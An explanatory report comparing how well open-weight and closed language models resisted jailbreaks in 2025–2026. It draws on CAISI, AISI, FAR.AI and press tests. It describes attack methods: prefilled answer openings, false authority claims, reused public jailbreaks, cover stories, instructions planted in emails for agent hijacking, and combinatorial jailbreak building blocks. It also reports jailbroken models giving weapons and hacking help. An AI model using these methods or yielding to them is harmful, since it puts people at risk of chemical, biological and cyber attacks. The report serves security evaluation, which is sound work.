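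Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, was almost as strict. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

CAISI found something similar when it assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026. It wrote 30 hacking requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, on subjects such as planning an attack, sabotage and evading security software. GLM-5.2 fully complied with few of them. However, a model that refused all 30 could still have a true compliance rate of up to about 11%. The test is therefore too small to show whether GLM-5.2 matched the American models, but it rules out the compliance rates that DeepSeek's models had in 2025.

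When a request did not state a harmful purpose, the open models were much more willing to comply. CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-writing tasks and counted the messages it sent, up to 300, before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. Kimi K3's safeguards also allowed this kind of work, and GLM-5.3 attempted all of Irregular's attack scenarios.

AISI had the same experience when it measured hacking skill. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that safeguards largely did not impede testing of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but the testers got past these refusals by retrying the task a few times.

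Biology is the clearest case of a remaining coverage gap. CAISI asked several models sensitive biological questions, and GLM-5.2 answered fewer than the other Chinese models but far more than the American models. Its answers also contained more relevant detail. CAISI graded compliance and detail without checking accuracy, so some answers may have been wrong. The American models also had their classifiers on, so the difference may come from filters as much as from training.

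### Jailbreaks of DeepSeek and Kimi models

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's refusals barely protected it against jailbreaks. The table shows the three types of attack Struppek and colleagues used on the model. A system message is a set of standing instructions that an application gives the model before the user's first message.

| Type of attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | Text the attacker must control |
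|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak made for an earlier model | 100% | about 15 minutes | user's message |
| False claim of special authority | 99.6% | about 45 minutes | user's message and system message |
| Pre-written opening for the answer | 99.6% | about 150 minutes | both of these and the start of the answer |

V4-Pro thus had full coverage of these requests and hardly any robustness, whereas R1 had been weak in both respects.

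The public jailbreak is the most informative of the three. Someone wrote it for DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared it on social media, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. A developer that trains its new model against known attacks would be expected to include one already circulating for its last model. Struppek and colleagues describe this as a risk of open-weight release, but they used DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have blocked a known text at any time. Openness therefore does not explain why the jailbreak still worked there.

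Kimi K3.1 Pro also combined good coverage with poor robustness. When Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine began each of its answers with the same short text, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The weakness extended to every kind of threat they tested.

This attack, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, is not quite comparable with those in the 2025 tests, in which the attacker could only send messages. A language model continues the text it is given, so an answer that begins with agreement is likely to go on agreeing. A company that runs a model as a service can stop customers from writing the start of an answer, but someone who runs the weights on their own hardware can always do it, without changing the weights. The 99.4% figure therefore measures a weakness that releasing the weights makes permanent. The public jailbreak of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, needed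 only an ordinary message.

Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, found another way past the safeguards of Moonshot's earlier models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. According to Mint, an Indian business newspaper, the jailbroken models discussed biological weapons and assassinations and offered further ideas of their own. Mindgard did not establish whether any of the information would work, and the published accounts give no success rate. The finding is evidence that a jailbreak existed, which was already likely, but it is little evidence of how easily a less skilled attacker could find one.

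Moonshot and Mindgard could both be right about the model. Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, a Romanian account of the BBC's reporting, quotes an email in which Moonshot told Mindgard that its model generally had a high refusal rate for such requests in internal evaluations. If those evaluations used plain requests, the claim is consistent with FAR.AI's figure of 0.3% for K3.1 Pro, and the jailbreak is consistent with the figure of 99.4%. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later, then published a post about the problem on 12 September. Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked it for comment.

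### GLM and the difference between public and tailored attacks

GLM-5.2 is the best evidence that an open-weight Chinese model had become more robust. For each model, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on the malicious hacking requests and reported the result for the one that worked best. Even with that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. CAISI doesn't say whether it chose the best jailbreak using the same 30 requests it used for the final score. If it did, luck would have raised the reported compliance rate, which makes a low rate more convincing.

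The jailbreaks also made GLM-5.2's answers less useful. CAISI counted how many relevant keywords appeared in each answer, and the most successful jailbreak usually lowered the count. An attacker who uses it may learn less than one who asks directly and isn't refused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, lost almost none of its ability when FAR.AI jailbroke it.

In a separate test of agent hijacking, CAISI planted malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. None of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, a sharp contrast with R1-0528's results in 2025. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. A model can be trained to recognise public attacks, so a test using only those attacks may overstate how much the gap has narrowed.

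Anthropic's tests of the next model, GLM-5.3, were less favourable, since even a cover story got past its safeguards most of the time. The later model and different attacks may explain the difference from CAISI's results, but so may the stated purpose of the requests. Wrapping one of CAISI's 30 requests in a public jailbreak usually leaves its malicious purpose visible, whereas a cover story replaces it with an innocent one. If GLM models refuse mainly when a request shows a bad purpose, that would explain both results and GLM-5.2's willingness to do exploit tasks that state no purpose. Nobody has tested this by sending the same requests to one model with the purpose stated, hidden and falsified.

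Such a jailbreak had also become more useful to attackers. According to The Straits Times, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models of 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in hacking skill, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap in hacking skill thus narrowed faster than the gap in resistance to tailored jailbreaks.

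### Expert time and the cost of jailbreaking closed models

The longest record for closed models comes from AISI, which has attacked models from most of the leading developers before or around their release. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, Davies (2025) measured progress by how long his team needed to find a universal jailbreak. One model took about 10 minutes, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold increase in expert effort, specifically for biological misuse.

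The 10 minutes and the seven hours measure slightly different things. Davies's team broke the earlier model with a public attack the team already knew, so the 10 minutes include hardly any searching. To break the later model, the team had to find a new attack. That is progress, since a model that resists known attacks keeps out most amateurs, but "40-fold" suggests more precision than two models can give. Davies called time a rough metric.

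The progress was also limited to certain subjects. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for narrow biological misuse requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. Jailbreak times for the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Cisco's 2025 test used HarmBench, where most requests have nothing to do with biology, so repeating that test might show much less improvement in closed models than AISI's times do.

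Davies attributed the improvement to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a competition to attack AI models that AISI ran with Gray Swan AI, models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance (R² = 0.097). More capable open models will therefore probably not become robust without that investment.

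The summary published with the talk also describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. That number may not apply to jailbreaks of unmodified models, because Davies spoke in the talk of attackers who could manipulate the weights directly.

FAR.AI took 15 to 150 minutes to jailbreak DeepSeek-V4-Pro, far less than the seven hours AISI needed for the more resistant closed model. The 15-minute public jailbreak is closest to AISI's 10-minute case. The two organisations used different requests and had staff with different skills, so the times can be compared only roughly. They suggest that in May 2026, DeepSeek's model was about as easy to jailbreak as a closed model that AISI had broken in 2025 or earlier.

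### Universal jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini

A few months later, FAR.AI compared closed models with each other. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote a few of their own. Some carry the harmful request, for example inside a story or document. Others add pressure or disguise the wording. A program drew 1,000 combinations of these building blocks at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500.

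They tested the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 each about chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first ran every combination on a small sample, then ran only the successful ones on the full set. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five fields.

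| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for a general audience. It is a statistical lower bound because the researchers found no universal jailbreak of either model from which to calculate a cost. The cost of breaking Grok 4.5 fell to $24 for hacking requests alone. These amounts measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with FAR.AI's software, so an attacker who had to build the tools would spend more.

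Three-quarters of the expert's combinations broke Grok 4.5 in at least one field, and almost half broke Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues found that the expert's attacks were strongest in the same fields as random attacks, which suggests that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

The grading was strict, and this affects how to read the zeros. Three automatic graders checked whether an answer complied, whether it addressed the request and how much harmful detail it contained, and an attack succeeded only if the answer passed all three. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those error rates applied evenly, the relationship would be

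measured success rate = 0.764 × true rate + 0.023 × (1 − true rate)

An attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to score more than 75%, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The zeros for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 do not rule out an attack that worked on 80% of requests, because it would score only about 62%. But in preliminary runs, the researchers' attacks rarely succeeded on the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so a large undetected weakness in the newer models is unlikely.

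Newer closed models were not always more secure. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. This fits AISI's observation that developers protect some subjects long before others. OpenAI's and Anthropic's previous models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had no universal jailbreaks either.

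These results agree with the developer comparisons from 2025, in which closed models from Google and xAI often did as badly as open ones. A gap remained between most open-weight models and those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not clearly resist the kinds of attack that anyone could copy better than GLM-5.2 did. That comparison draws on tests from two laboratories, so it can't be used to rank the three models.

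### Attacks on the best-defended models

FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but other attacks might still have worked. Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks. They left out methods that repeatedly query a model and adjust to its responses, because these cost too much to run across thousands of combinations, but noted that such methods can be especially effective on the most robust models. In February 2026, AISI had described one such method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

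A research team also reportedly bypassed the safety classifier on Anthropic's Fable 5 the day the model was released in June 2026. BestHub's *How a Chinese Team Bypassed Fable 5's Safety Classifier* describes a classifier that intercepts requests on subjects such as hacking and weapons, then either rejects them or passes them to the more cautious Opus 4.8. Familiar tricks such as role-play and rephrasing failed, but the team got past the classifier in under five seconds, according to the headline. BestHub is a minor technology site and a weak source, so the claim deserves less weight than the FAR.AI and AISI tests.

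The reports of a launch-day bypass and of FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak in July could both be accurate. The bypass may have used a new technique that FAR.AI's 67 building blocks did not include, or Anthropic may have fixed the flaw in the weeks between. Getting one answer past a classifier is also much easier than finding a method that works on three quarters of a field's requests.

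Anthropic later re-deployed Fable 5 worldwide and published a list of the cybersecurity harms that its classifiers were and were not designed to block. The list helps testers tell a permitted answer from a failed safeguard. Anthropic also proposed a draft scale for jailbreak severity.

### Removing dangerous skills and withholding weights

Chinese developers responded to the risk of misuse partly by changing what they released. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because it considered the model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Before publishing the weights in August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems.

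Moonshot went further and deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking material from its training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept the general programming tasks. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released version succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these measures.

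The share of failures doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded in about four out of five attempts. The test was also Moonshot's own. The company announced the model on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November, so nobody outside it could check the figures at launch (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Unlike training a model to refuse, removing a skill makes a successful jailbreak less useful. It doesn't reduce the jailbreak rate, as FAR.AI's 99.4% for the same model shows. It still works after an attacker strips out the refusals, at least until someone trains the skill back in. In October 2026, AISI tested a similar approach on open-weight protein models. Filtering the training data was effective and selective, but the effect did not necessarily last after further training. It is unknown whether the same holds for hacking skill in a language model. Hacking may be harder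 to separate out because it draws on the same knowledge of code that makes the model a good programmer.

Other companies made similar choices. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had reduced its Hy4 model's hacking functions before release, and that Alibaba had launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. They linked these decisions to a draft rule from China's Ministry of Commerce, published in October, that would ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also restrict overseas use of models that officials consider "world-leading". Also in October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

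Alibaba's decision had a precedent, since it had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025. But if more companies keep their strongest models closed, comparisons between open and closed models will change even when no model does. Suppose that open models have an average jailbreak rate of 60% and closed ones 30%, and that the developer of one of the most easily jailbroken open models replaces it with a closed model that is no more robust. The open average would fall and the closed average would rise. Anyone tracking the gap would need to follow the same developers over time instead of the two groups.

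Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing cyberattack material from the training data balanced cost and effectiveness well, although no method can eliminate the risk. The policy also does not cover most subjects. The published descriptions of the Moonshot and Tencent changes concern hacking, while GLM-5.2's weakest results in CAISI's test of plain requests were in biology. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, expected models' biological ability to reach a dangerous threshold soon.

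### Why no common test tracks the gap

The closest thing to a shared measure is *aiXamine*, a public testing platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran it on more than 120 open and closed models, leaving the providers' filters on to test what users encounter. Its jailbreak score combines three kinds of attack: manipulative instructions or role-play, requests in code or cipher, and prompts that an attacking language model keeps rewriting. A higher score means a model resists these attacks better.

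| Model | Weights | Jailbreak robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | open | about 99 |
| Claude 4.5 | closed | 98.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 91.9 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3 | closed | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 51.8 |

On this evidence the gap had disappeared for Alibaba, whose Qwen3-235B had answered 63.5% of the FlagEval group's jailbreak prompts in 2025. OpenAI's open model did as well as GPT-5. However, the three attacks and some of the requests had been public for years, and developers can train against them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, scored high against old attacks but failed completely against a newer one. The test also cannot rank models when several score close to 100.

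Using the same attacks every year would make progress look too fast, while changing them would make results from different years incomparable. Timm and colleagues adapted published techniques instead of copying them because they expected providers to have patched the exact texts. Their results are more realistic for an attacker in July 2026, but they aren't comparable with Cisco's from January 2025. CAISI also changed its method, reporting results for one common jailbreak in 2025 and for the best of 30 in 2026. Its 30 hacking requests cover only one subject.

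The laboratories also report different quantities. CAISI counts fully compliant answers, AISI counts hours of expert work, and FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks and converts them into dollars. A model that complied with 60% of requests under every attack would do very badly in CAISI's test, but FAR.AI's would find no universal jailbreaks because no single attack would reach the 75% threshold.

FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard whenever developers release new models, so it could still become a regular measure. All seven models in the first edition were closed. Adding DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need some care, because Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of it to write many of the requests and the sample answers behind the grading rubrics. Graders working from those rubrics might favour DeepSeek's way of answering, which would make its jailbreaks look more successful than another model's.

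Even a perfect test introduced now could not fully recover the trend since 2025. Anyone with enough hardware can still run the original R1 and try the latest attacks on it. But once OpenAI or Anthropic retires a closed model, outsiders lose access to both the model and its filters, so they cannot repeat Cisco's tests on it and have only the figures Cisco recorded at the time.
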